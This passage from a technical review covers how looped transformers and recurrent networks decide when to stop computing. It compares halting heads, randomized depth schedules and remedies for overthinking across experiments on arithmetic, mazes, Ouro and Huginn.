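The four methods differ in how many steps the network takes in training, but all check the answer at only one step per example. The fixed schedule always runs for 20 steps, and the length-matched schedule runs for $n$ steps on an input of length $n$. The randomized schedule adds a random whole number between −5 and 5 to $n$, keeping the total between 1 and 20.

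The fourth method trains a halting head by reward. The head gives each step a probability, and the network draws one step $\tau$ at random and answers there. The block then learns from the error at that step, while the head's weights $\phi$ change in the direction

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\tau \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\phi(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability the head gave to step $\tau$ on input $x$, $R$ is minus the error, and $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. If the error at step 12 is 0.2 when the recent average is 0.5, then $R - b$ is 0.3 and step 12 becomes more likely. A small bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, encourages the head to keep trying different steps. The head's own training signal doesn't flow back into the block, so the head cannot reshape the states directly, as an end token can. But it still chooses the steps at which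 the block is trained.

In tests, the networks trained with the fixed schedule stop at step 20, those trained with the length-matched or randomized schedule stop at step $n$, and the reward-trained networks stop at the most probable step up to step 30. Each table cell gives oracle accuracy followed by policy accuracy, in percent, averaged over the test lengths.

| Task | Fixed | Length-matched | Randomized | Reward-trained |
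|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 34.2 / 17.8 | 22.1 / 14.3 | 30.9 / 29.6 | 45.0 / 39.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 84.6 / 51.8 | 66.6 / 34.2 | 88.2 / 85.4 | 97.5 / 93.2 |
| Unique Set | 66.1 / 24.4 | 78.5 / 64.5 | 73.2 / 68.8 | 82.8 / 77.5 |
| Copy | 62.3 / 33.0 | 68.7 / 43.8 | 55.9 / 54.4 | 43.2 / 41.3 |

Reward-trained stopping did best on the first three tasks by both measures, but most of its errors on addition were probably not stopping errors. On average, 55% of the sums had no right answer at any step searched, and oracle accuracy was only 5.8 points higher than policy accuracy. The fixed schedule lost much more, missing about half of the sums that its networks got right at some step and almost two thirds of such problems on Unique Set.

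On Copy, the reward-trained networks had the lowest oracle accuracy. Their results varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 13.2 for the length-matched schedule. Their stopping rule selected nearly all the correct answers the networks produced, but the networks produced few. The randomized schedule had lower oracle accuracy than the length-matched one on this task but higher policy accuracy, which matters more when the correct answers aren't known in advance.

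### What the gap between the accuracies can show

Kuo and colleagues warn that the difference between oracle and policy accuracy doesn't measure only stopping errors. Their oracle searches steps 1 to $n+2$, while the reward-trained policy may choose any step up to 30. For inputs of length 20 and 25, the search ends at steps 22 and 27, so the policy can choose later steps that the oracle never considers. The two averages can also come from different sets of runs, in which case their difference doesn't compare the same networks throughout.

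The search range also limits which stopping errors can be detected. The length-matched policy stops at step $n$, and the oracle search ends at step $n+2$. The 32-point difference on Dyck-1 must therefore come from answers that were right before step $n$ or within the two steps after it. If a network needed $1.25n$ steps, its premature halts would count as "never right". This could matter for addition, since the decimal network that Ibrahimli and colleagues trained on up to 20 digits seems to have needed slightly more than one step per digit.

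The reward-trained policy has a different limit, because the accuracy test capped it at 30 steps, even on 60-digit numbers. The test assigned any probability on later steps to step 30, which probably made that step the most likely choice for the longest inputs. When Kuo and colleagues examined the policy's halting distribution over 60 steps, the probability moved smoothly to later steps as the numbers got longer, even beyond the training range, so the head had not learned to stop at a fixed time.

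This cap could account for all of the 5.8-point difference or none of it. Average oracle accuracy on addition was at least 90% at 30 digits. If it was no lower at 20 and 25 digits, the overall average of 45.0% implies that it was only about 20% on numbers of 35 to 60 digits. That is still enough correct answers for the cap to explain the whole difference. Repeating the test with a cap of 60 would help show how much the cap matters.

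### How a halting rule collapses

Training can push a halting rule towards the same step on every input. Kuo and colleagues saw this when they removed the entropy bonus from reward training. The head settled on a small number of steps, and oracle accuracy on longer additions fell from 45.0% to 12.5%, below the 26.3% they measured with a training cap of five steps. Oracle accuracy uses the best step for each input, so the head's poor halting at test time can't explain the fall. The block had learned a worse computation because nearly all its training came at a few early steps.

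The bonus needs careful tuning. Its weight was 0.001 in the main experiments, so spreading the probability evenly over 20 steps would give a bonus of about 0.003, and always choosing the same step would give none. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus for spreading is a hundred times larger, and oracle accuracy was 31.3%.

The PonderNet loss can cause a similar collapse through a feedback loop, because it trains the block more at the steps to which the head already gives more probability. Suppose the head puts 60% of the probability on step 8 and 40% on step 12, and both start with the same error. Step 8 gets 1.5 times as much weight in the loss as step 12. If its error then falls to 0.2 while the error at step 12 falls only to 0.3, the head learns to put more probability on step 8. Step 12 then gets even less training, although it might have been the more useful step for longer inputs.

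Kuo and colleagues suggest this feedback as one possible reason their PonderNet-style networks were sensitive to the order of the training data and often ended up with a nearly deterministic halting distribution, even with some entropy regularization.

A collapse can also go towards the largest number of steps. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, describes how this happens. Later loops usually predict text a little better at first, so the gate favors them. They then receive more training and improve further, until the model always uses the last loop. Ouro's developers added an entropy term to counter this. For a cap of $T$ steps, the term is equivalent to a uniform prior, because

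$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = -H(p) + \log T$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the halting distribution. They chose a uniform prior over PonderNet's geometric one because it doesn't favor early stopping.

In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) froze a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion parameters and repeated three of its middle layers, with some added components. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, accuracy was 50.0% with one loop and 54.7% with two. Halting heads trained with ACT and PonderNet objectives nevertheless collapsed to one loop on every question, at all three penalty strengths tested for each method. Few questions benefited from extra loops, so the penalty outweighed the benefit. The researchers caution that this result comes from adding the heads to a frozen model and doesn't refute either method when the whole network is trained together.

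The direction of collapse therefore seems to depend on whether extra steps improve the training answers enough to outweigh the penalty for taking them. Easy training problems would tend to favor early stopping. But a head that collapses to the training cap can also stop too early on harder inputs, if it has learned to stop at that step whether or not the answer is ready.

### Why varying the depth steadies the results

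The randomized schedule prevents collapse by construction, and it makes networks less sensitive to the exact stopping step. The network may have to answer an input of length 12 correctly after 7 steps in one training update and after 17 in another, so it learns to finish a little early and then keep its answer. If it still does this on longer inputs, a policy that stops at step $n$ has some room for error in both directions. This fits the results on addition, where randomization reduced the difference between oracle and policy accuracy from 7.8 points to 1.3.

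It also makes separate training runs more alike. Kuo and colleagues explain this by writing the training gradient at $k$ steps as

$$G_k = \bar{G} + \xi_k$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the part that nearby step counts share and $\xi_k$ is the part specific to $k$ steps. Varying the number of steps averages out the specific parts. If these have length at most $B$ and the overlap between any two of them is at most $\rho B^2$, then with $m$ equally likely step counts the average gradient satisfies

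$$\|\mathbb{E}[G_k] - \bar{G}\|^2 \le B^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With 11 step counts and $\rho = 0$, averaging reduces the specific part to at most 30% of its original size. With $\rho = 0.5$, the limit is 74%, so averaging helps much less when the specific parts point in similar directions.

This argument doesn't show that $\bar{G}$ leads to a method that works on longer inputs. One network might learn a general way of adding, while another learns a separate solution for each length, as the networks of Moosa and colleagues seem to have done. Both can give the right answer at every step count used in training, so varying the step count doesn't distinguish them. Randomization could make all the runs settle on a method that fails beyond 20 digits.

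The experiments support this distinction. Randomizing the fixed schedule by up to five steps reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 to 4.7 points but left average oracle accuracy on addition at 34.2%. Kuo and colleagues also trained networks on every step count in the window at once, without random choice. The standard deviation was 3.9 points, compared with 5.9 for random choice and 9.9 for the length-matched schedule, so the steadying effect doesn't require randomness. But average oracle accuracy was 27.6%, slightly below the 30.9% for random choice.

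### Teaching the head when to continue

Another remedy is to train the head on whether further steps actually help. Ouro's developers do this in a second stage of training, in which they freeze the language model and adjust only the gate. If $I_t$ is the reduction in error from loop $t-1$ to loop $t$, or zero if the error did not fall, the target probability of continuing after loop $t$ is

$$w_t = \sigma\left(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\right)$$

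An improvement of 0.05 gives a target probability of 0.90 for continuing. With no improvement, the target is still 0.44, so the gate never learns to stop with a probability much above one half. This may be why a similar objective in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* tended to make networks stop later than a PonderNet-style objective did, without improving results.

The target can also encourage premature halting because it depends only on the most recent improvement. Suppose the errors after loops 1 to 4 are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. After loop 2 the target favors stopping, although two more loops would reduce the error to 0.2. Maze solvers whose output stays blank for the first few steps could have this problem.

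The halting head in *RecurTrace* is instead trained to continue whenever any later loop reduces the error by more than a set margin, so in this example its target after loop 2 would be "continue". With this head and a minimum of two loops, the model scored 56.9% on MathQA, while choosing the best depth for each question using the correct answer gave 61.0%.

Requiring two loops instead of one raised the number of correct answers from 1,199 to 1,313 out of 2,400, and the head added only another 53. It continued past the second loop on about 65 questions, where the extra loops corrected 56 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Without the two-loop minimum, this head also stopped mostly after one loop. These questions were not harder than the training data by any stated measure, so the result doesn't show that the head would run more steps when a harder problem needs them.

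Even a head that is almost always right can stop long runs too early, because it has more chances to make a mistake. Wang and colleagues tested their box-swapping network on sequences of 512 moves, 16 times the longest in training. It got 77.8% of the sequences right when it stopped at the first "finished" signal, compared with 93.2% when the researchers supplied the correct number of steps. They attribute the loss to brief false signals. A 0.035% chance of a false signal at each step would end about one run in six too early over 511 steps, but only about one in 90 over the 31 steps before the end of the longest training problem, so the flaw would be easy to miss in training.

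Waiting for confirmation removed most of these errors. Requiring the signal at six of eight successive steps gave 92.9%, while requiring it at all eight gave 90.3%. Under the stricter rule, the network sometimes ran for so long that its answer deteriorated before it stopped. The best rule also depends on how the head was trained. When Wang and colleagues added the "finished" signal to an already trained network, the signal faded within two steps. The six-of-eight rule therefore never stopped the network, but stopping at the first signal worked well.

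Some problems allow a more direct check on the answer. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* proposes CRAM, a method for puzzles that gives each candidate solution a score called an energy. CRAM stops at the first candidate whose energy is no higher than a threshold fitted to the training solutions. In tests on 412,786 Sudoku puzzles and 1,000 mazes, it never stopped on a wrong answer. Such a rule can prevent premature halting where a low score reliably identifies a correct solution, but the network still has to produce that solution before it reaches the cap.

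## Why extra steps may not produce a correct answer

Running a network for longer helps only if its repeated block still makes progress on harder inputs and from states that training seldom reached. In the decimal addition experiment, the network still took a suitable number of steps and answered accurately on sums much longer than those in training. In several other experiments, networks took more steps on harder inputs but still answered incorrectly, or reached correct answers and then lost them by continuing to run.

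### More steps without a general method

Nobody can say how much computation a word in ordinary text needs, so it is hard to check whether a halting head allocates steps where they are useful. Moosa and colleagues therefore used artificial tasks whose difficulty they could adjust or measure.

| Task | What the network has to do | Measure of difficulty | Training range | Step cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
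| MANO | work out an arithmetic expression modulo 23 | number of operations | 3 to 16 | 14 |
| BREVO | list everything that a node in a graph depends on, in order | number of nodes | 3 to 30 | 6 |
| DEPO | move a given number of places around a cycle | number of moves | up to 4 | 6 |
| CLRS-Text | solve 23 textbook algorithm problems | input size | a sparse set of sizes | 6 |
| LANO | continue strings from an artificial grammar | a parser's work at each symbol | one grammar | 6 |

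MANO expressions put each operator before its operands, so × + 9 17 8 means (9 + 17) × 8. The sum is 26, which is 3 modulo 23. Multiplying 3 by 8 gives 24, which is 1 modulo 23. Each extra operator adds one calculation.

The network, ANIRA (Adaptive Neural Iterative Reasoning Architectures), has an ordinary transformer layer, then the repeated block, then another ordinary layer. It chooses a halt step for each token. Once a token halts, the network freezes its state, though other tokens can still attend to it. ANIRA uses one of the two heads described earlier. ANIRA-E sets every token's halt step before the repeated block starts, while ANIRA-O decides after each step whether to halt each token. Both versions have the same training loss, so differences between them should mostly come from when they make the halting decision.

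Both versions took more steps on harder problems, although the training data contained no difficulty labels. On MANO and BREVO, the networks first increased their step counts, often almost to the cap, and learned easy problems before hard ones. Later they used fewer steps without losing accuracy. The step penalty seems to have removed steps that easy problems didn't need.

On the textbook algorithms, the step counts carried over to sizes missing from training, but accuracy fell sharply, including at sizes between the trained ones. This may be because a step count is a single number, so a head trained on sizes 8 and 12 can easily produce a sensible value for size 10. Sorting ten items correctly is much harder.

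Moosa and colleagues tested four networks on MANO expressions with more than 16 operations: ANIRA-E, ANIRA-O, a looped network that always ran to the cap of 14 steps, and an ordinary transformer without shared weights. All four were almost perfect within the training range and got much worse beyond it. ANIRA-O declined more slowly than ANIRA-E and the fixed looped network, but its accuracy was still low on the longest expressions. The fixed looped network is a useful control because it had no halting head that could stop it early, so its errors must have come from the computation or from the cap. A test with a higher cap would help separate these causes.

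### Deciding before the computation or during it

Moosa and colleagues examined halting on BREVO to find out what the two heads respond to. Solving BREVO involves searching a graph, so they could compare each answer token's expected number of steps with features of the graph and with the state of the search. The table shows how much the expected number of steps changes with each additional unit of a feature, controlling for graph size.

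| Feature | ANIRA-E (decides before) | ANIRA-O (decides during) |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that depend directly on this one | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Depth of the search | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Nodes waiting to be searched | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes that this output makes available | −0.079 | −0.286 |

ANIRA-E's step count mainly followed fixed properties of the graph. ANIRA-O's count also followed the state of the search. Removing graph size from the regression lowered the share of variation in step count that it explained by 28 percentage points for ANIRA-E, but by only 5 for ANIRA-O.

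This difference fits the information available to each head. ANIRA-O could reproduce any decision made in advance by not using the later states. The early head could reproduce ANIRA-O's decisions only if it were large enough to compute the whole solution, which would defeat the purpose of deciding with little compute.

The regression doesn't prove that ANIRA-O tracks its own progress. The search depth at each node could be calculated from the graph in advance, so the head might be responding to a property of the input that correlates with progress. As with the addition network, altering the internal state partway through would be a stronger test. Any such tracking gave ANIRA-O only a modest advantage on longer MANO expressions and didn't prevent the failures on the textbook algorithms.

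### How a halting head can damage the computation

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* examines how training a halting head affects the repeated block. The researchers trained looped transformers on MANO expressions with up to 10 operations and allowed at most six steps. Some networks had a halting head and a PonderNet-style loss. Others had no head and minimized

$$\sum_{t=1}^{6} \pi_t\, \ell_t$$

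where $\ell_t$ is the error at step $t$ and $\pi_t$ is a fixed weight, the same for every expression. One set of weights was uniform. Another was geometric: 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07 for the first five steps, with the remaining 0.17 on the last.

In the main comparison, the networks without a halting head stopped during testing when the score of the most likely answer exceeded that of the runner-up by a set margin. The table shows the average number of steps needed to reach each level of accuracy, over three training runs. The halting heads had one or two layers, and the researchers chose the best prior strength $\beta$ for each kind.

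| Training | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform weights | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| One-layer head, uniform prior | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
| Two-layer head, uniform prior | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
| Fixed geometric weights | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| One-layer head, geometric prior | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer head, geometric prior | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

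A halting head can harm the block in two ways. It weights the errors unevenly, so steps it rarely chooses get less training. Its training signal also flows back into the states it reads, so the block has to produce states that lead to both suitable halting probabilities and right answers, and these demands can conflict.

The heads put more probability on later steps for harder expressions, but forced exits show that the answers at those steps were often wrong, so the choice of step was not the main problem. One example is the network mentioned earlier that scored only 76.1% after all six steps. It had a geometric prior with $\beta = 0.1$, and other settings did much better, so the loss of accuracy depends on how the head is trained.

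The researchers then froze the trained networks and fitted new halting heads to their states. These heads controlled when the network stopped but couldn't change its computation. On networks trained with fixed weights, they came close to last-step accuracy with far fewer steps on average. On networks that had been trained together with a halting head, the same kinds of head did no better than the original ones.

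This test largely rules out heads that were too simple or trained too briefly as the explanation. The limit was in the states that joint training had produced. The test doesn't establish whether the uneven weights or the head's own training signal did more damage. Training a head that still weights the errors, but whose training signal doesn't reach the block, would help separate the two effects.

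All these accuracies are for expressions within the training range. In an appendix, the researchers also tested expressions with more than 10 operations, but only on the fixed-weight networks, and they reported no accuracies. The networks stayed uncertain for more steps on longer expressions, and their states tended to keep changing for longer. A halting rule based on confidence would therefore run for more steps on these expressions, but it could still reach the cap without finding the answer. The researchers caution that accuracy may fall beyond the training range, which seems likely given the results of Moosa and colleagues on longer MANO expressions.

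The damage was not noticeable on parity with 1 to 40 bits, the training range. Networks with fixed weights averaged 99.0% to 99.6% accuracy in about 1.3 steps, and those with halting heads were about as accurate but took somewhat longer. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

Ouro's training was already finished, so the researchers could change only its stopping rule. They compared its gate with simple rules based on confidence or on how much the state was changing. Across two model sizes and six question-answering benchmarks, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the 12 comparisons, took fewer steps in seven, and did both in three. It was never more than 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the gate, and at worst it was 1.8 points less accurate. Ouro's gate is therefore competitive with rules that need no training, but not clearly better. It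 is unknown whether the gate harmed the model's computation, because testing this would require a version of Ouro trained without it.

### Losing an answer by running on

A network can also reach the right answer and then change it to a wrong one. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* named this problem overthinking in 2022 and proposed two remedies.

Recall supplies the original input to the block again at every step. Without it, the state holds the network's only copy of the problem, and small errors can gradually corrupt that copy. Progressive training runs the network for a random number of steps, then uses the resulting state as a new starting point. The network must reach the answer after a further random number of steps, and the training signal doesn't reach back to the earlier ones. This discourages behavior tied to a particular step number, such as a computation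 that works only at step 30.

The researchers trained networks to compute running parities of 32-bit strings in at most 30 steps, then tested them on 512-bit strings. With both remedies, the networks solved more than 97% of the strings after about 200 steps. Without recall, they solved a handful at most. Networks with recall alone eventually became just as accurate but took about twice as many steps. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes and tested on 59 × 59 mazes had an average accuracy of 97% with both remedies and 83% with recall alone.

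Further tests showed that recall lets the network recover when its state is erased or replaced. When the researchers erased the state after 50 steps, the network solved the maze again from the input. When they replaced the state with one from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze in its input.

The paper concludes that such networks need no stopping rule, because extra steps do no harm. Someone still has to choose a number of steps large enough for the hardest input, and easy inputs then take just as long. A halting head could save the unneeded steps on easy inputs, and its task would be easier than usual because only stopping too early would cause errors.

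Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general explanation in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network path independent if, for a given input, it reaches the same long-run behavior from any starting state. For example, repeatedly replacing $x$ with $(x+1)/2$ approaches 1 from any starting value, whereas repeatedly replacing $x$ with $x+1$ gives a result that depends on both the starting value and the number of steps.

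Researchers tested whether a network's final state depends on its starting state. They ran the network on one input, ran it again on the same input from the final state of a different input, and compared the directions of the two final states. A score of 1 means the directions are identical. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. When the researchers searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the first network still solved every maze and the second solved none.

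One experiment changed path independence directly in 12 networks trained to compute running parity. Training from random starting states, or with random numbers of steps, raised both the path-independence score and accuracy on longer strings. Penalizing path independence lowered both. These changes may have affected other properties too, but they are stronger evidence that path independence improves accuracy than a correlation across networks. The score can also help check an individual answer when the correct one is unknown, because path-independent answers on this task were much more likely to be correct.

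Path independence doesn't guarantee a correct method. The maze solver PI-Net was trained to be path-independent and still gave wrong answers on large mazes and on mazes with loops.

### Stable states and lasting answers

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) explains why these remedies help and where they fall short by studying fixed points, which are states that another step leaves unchanged. Under the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$, the state shrinks toward 0 from any input $x_0$, so the input is lost. With recall, the rule becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + x_0$, and the state settles at $2x_0$, which still depends on the input.

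Labovich proves a broader version of this contrast. For almost all settings of its weights, a network without recall has only isolated fixed points, and these exist before it receives any input. The input can only influence which one the network reaches. With recall, a stable fixed point $x^*$ can change smoothly with the input:

$$\frac{dx^*}{dx_0} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x^*}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_0}$$

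Here $f$ is one step of the network. In the example, the formula gives $(1 - 0.5)^{-1} \times 1 = 2$.

Rescaling the state after each step makes stable fixed points easier to reach. Labovich's best networks with rescaling beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess puzzles. But the theory gives necessary but not sufficient conditions. It covers behavior near a fixed point and doesn't ensure that the network gets close to one, or that the one it reaches holds the right answer. The same caution applies to the model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), which halts when its state reaches a fixed point and has a modified design that limits oscillation around that point.

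Overthinking also affects larger pretrained models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, ran Ouro and LoopVL, a looped model for images and text, beyond their usual depths. They suggest that overthinking happens because the first step often changes the state so much that later steps can't correct a mistake, and because small changes in later steps can move the state away from a right answer.

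Their remedy leaves the original model frozen and trains small additions that adjust the direction and size of each update. If $\Delta$ is the adjusted update for one token, its new state is

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \eta\,\Delta\,\min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|\Delta\|}\right)$$

The limit $c$ shortens unusually large updates, and the trained factor $\eta$ lies between 0 and 2. With $c = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, an update of length 10 would shrink to 2. The table shows LoopVL's scores on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts.

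| Version | Usual depth | 1.5 times the depth | Twice the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LoopVL | 76.3 | 56.8 | 14.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7 | 73.0 | 65.9 |
| Controlled updates | 74.4 | 74.0 | 72.6 |

The controlled updates preserved most of the score at twice the usual depth, but no version with extra steps beat the original model at its usual depth. The updates therefore mainly helped the model keep its answers. The experiment used the same questions at every depth, so it doesn't show that extra steps would let the model solve harder ones.

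Zhou and colleagues distinguished between computing an answer and retaining it over further steps. Their networks received the rules of a small machine with four to eight states and had to track its state through 32 inputs. Networks trained only on the final answer at step 32 were always right at that step, but their accuracy fell to 60.8% one step later and to 22.3% by step 64.

Checking one randomly chosen position in each training example, instead of always the last, raised accuracy at step 64 to 99.8%. The network works out the tenth position by about step 10, but training may check it at step 32, so the network has to keep the answer until then. On longer inputs, this method was less accurate than training that always checked the last position but varied the number of steps, scoring 82.7% compared with 93.0% on 64 inputs and 96 steps.

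The experiment also raises doubts about one part of progressive training, cutting off the training signal from the earlier steps. When Zhou and colleagues did this, only one of three networks learned the task properly. With the full signal and the same random numbers of steps, all three learned it and kept 97.9% of their answers at step 64. The benefit in the 2022 experiments may therefore have come from varying the number of steps, although those networks had a different design.

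Freezing answers too early was as harmful here as in the maze test described earlier. When Zhou and colleagues froze each position at the step where its answer first appeared, accuracy on the final position dropped from 100% to 4–6% in two kinds of network that otherwise kept their answers well. Freezing two to four steps later restored accuracy. ANIRA also freezes each token when it halts, but it does so during training too, so its block can adapt.

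### Setting the number of steps by hand

In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025), Altabaa, Chen and colleagues removed the halting decision. They trained on networks of arithmetic formulas modulo 23, in which some values depend on others. The training problems had up to 32 values, and the test problems had up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every value was right.

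The number of steps is proportional to the problem's depth, which is the length of the longest chain of values in which each depends on the one before. For $a = 9$, $b = 17$, $c = a + b$ and $d = 8c$, with arithmetic modulo 23, the network should fill in $a$ and $b$ at step 1, $c = 3$ at step 2, and $d = 1$ at step 3. At step $t$, training checks every value with a depth of $t$ or less.

Even with this supervision, the version with ordinary continuous states did not extrapolate reliably, and its accuracy gradually fell as the problems grew. The number of steps still increased with depth, so a halting error can't explain this. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that build up until the states no longer resemble those in training.

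Converting the state into symbols after every step helped considerably. If the state for $c$ is slightly off but still closest to "3", the network stores exactly "3". This removes small errors but can't fix a wrong symbol. If the network stores "4" instead, $d$ becomes 32 modulo 23, or 9. The researchers therefore also corrupted some stored values during training so that the network would learn to correct them. With both changes, the network solved almost all problems at every size tested, up to four times the largest in training. A transformer that wrote out its reasoning as text began to fail soon after about 40 values.

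To use the method, the designer has to know the depth of each problem, the correct intermediate values and a suitable set of symbols. A halting head would remove only the need to know the depth in testing, and it might be hard to train from the symbols alone. Training ignores values that are too deep to compute at a given step, so the network can fill them in early with guesses. A head that stopped as soon as every value was present could then stop before the values were correct.

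## Step limits in larger reasoning models

Looped networks now include language models trained on trillions of words and small puzzle solvers that beat far larger language models at Sudoku. Many have a halting head, but in most published tests the head either cannot run the network for more steps than it took in training or is not used after training. The results are therefore better evidence about how the repeated block performs with extra steps than about whether a halting head would allow them.

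### Ouro beyond four loops

Ouro has a 1.4-billion-parameter version with 24 layers and a 2.6-billion-parameter version with 48, and each loop passes through all the layers. Its exit gate allows at most four loops, however hard the question. To test the effect of more loops, Ouro's developers ignored the gate and forced exits at every loop count from one to eight.

The table gives some of their scores, in percent, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OlympiadBench has olympiad-level science problems, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. The "Thinking" versions were trained further to write out their reasoning before answering.

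| Model and test | 1 loop | 4 loops | 5 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base, MMLU | 41.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B base, MMLU | 51.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 1.4B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
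| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 46.0 | 24.3 |

The base models lose only two or three points on MMLU by the eighth loop, but the larger Thinking model loses about half its score on both harder tests. Long answers may account for some of this, because each token is another chance for a mistake. If the extra loops caused an unrecoverable mistake at one token in 10,000, they would ruin 39% of 5,000-token answers. But the smaller Thinking model also writes out its reasoning, and it loses much less.

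The training history may also explain the difference. Ouro trained with eight loops for the first 3 trillion of its 7.7 trillion training tokens. The developers then cut the number to four because training had become unstable, and at that point they made the 48-layer model by duplicating the layers of the 24-layer one. So only the 24-layer stack ever ran for eight loops in training. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

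Extra loops didn't make everything worse. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the models' responses kept getting safer beyond four loops.

All these tests change the number of loops but keep the questions the same. They show that Ouro mostly can't use a fifth loop, so raising the cap would not help much even if the gate handled the extra loops well.

### What the gate contributes within four loops

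The Ouro paper also compares ways of stopping early on MMLU. At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate scored about 64% after ordinary pretraining and 66% after a second stage of training, which teaches it whether another loop reduces the error. The 1.4B model scored 60.4% with two fixed loops and 66.7% with three, so choosing between the two at random for each question would give about 63.6%. Against that baseline, the gate's gain after ordinary pretraining looks smaller than the "substantial" improvement on fixed exits that the paper describes. Most of the gate's benefit at this depth seems to come from the second stage. An untrained rule that stops when the internal state changes little between loops came within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

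Later work also found simple rules hard to beat. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, several of them rivaled the gate. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* found no clear advantage for its trained probe over an untrained rule that compares the answer probabilities of successive loops. Compared with Ouro's gate, the probe skipped from 2.2 percentage points less of the computation to 5.3 points more, depending on the accuracy requirement.

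These savings are estimates. Ouro's released code always computes all four loops, then uses the gate to choose one loop's output for each token, so an early exit saves no computation.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* also cites two findings about Ouro's text generation. Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) studied eight looped models and found that, in most of them, the model's top choice for the large majority of tokens is already final in the first loop. Ouro's gate fires several loops after that. An engineering test posted on GitHub found that one gate setting used about 55% of the loops and lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 7.35 points. So the gate may run too long on most tokens and still stop too early on a few important ones, such as the digits of an intermediate result, and an average step count would not show either error.

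### A model trained at many depths

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, took a different approach with a 3.5-billion-parameter language model called Huginn. It has two layers that encode the text, a block of four layers that repeats, and two layers that produce the prediction. The number of steps $r$ varied at random during training:

$$\tau \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\log 32 - \tfrac{1}{8},\ \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad r \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(e^{\tau}) + 1$$

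Most draws are below 32, but the distribution has a long tail. By this formula, about one draw in 20 is above 64. To save memory, training backpropagates gradients through only the last eight steps of each run.

Huginn's accuracy rises with the number of steps and then levels off at a point that depends on the task. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, it is close to its best after eight steps. Its accuracy on GSM8K is 0% with one step and 34.8% with 32. A version with averaged weights reached 38.6% with 64 steps.

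Huginn's result at 64 steps looks like the benefit of randomized depth that Kuo and colleagues found on small tasks, but the comparison with Ouro has two weaknesses. Sixty-four steps lie within Huginn's training range, so the result doesn't show what happens beyond it. Huginn also starts from a random state and receives the encoded input again at every step. Experiments on mazes and parity linked both features to stable long runs, and Ouro's loop has neither, so the difference between the models can't be attributed to varied depth alone.

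Huginn has no halting head. To stop early, Geiping and colleagues compare its predictions at successive steps and end the run once the KL divergence between them falls below 0.0005. On a conversation benchmark, this lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56. On MMLU questions, the model stopped earliest on high school mathematics and took 3.5 more steps on average on moral scenarios.

The rule measures how long a prediction keeps changing, which can be a short time even for a problem the model cannot solve, so stopping early doesn't show that the mathematics was easier. Huginn scores 31.4% on MMLU as a whole, where guessing gets 25%, so many of its predictions must have settled on wrong answers.

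There is better evidence that Huginn can use more steps when it has more to process. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 steps when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. But the researchers set the number of steps in this test, and the questions themselves didn't get harder.

### Settling too slowly or too soon

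A rule that stops a model when its internal state settles can let it run long after the answer is ready. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) shows how a slowly fading oscillation can cause this delay. If the oscillation affects the rest of the state, the whole state settles only as fast as the oscillation fades. An oscillation that halves at every step shrinks to a thousandth of its size in about 10 steps, but one that loses a tenth per step takes 66. As with the settling rule on mazes, the delay need not reflect how hard the problem is.

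In tests on trained puzzle solvers, including one that halts when its state reaches a fixed point, the oscillating part of the state was removed once, close to the solution, and the network then ran as usual. It settled sooner and gave the same answer. Suppressing the oscillation throughout the run, before the answer was stable, made the network less accurate, so oscillation can be useful early in a run even when it only delays settling at the end.

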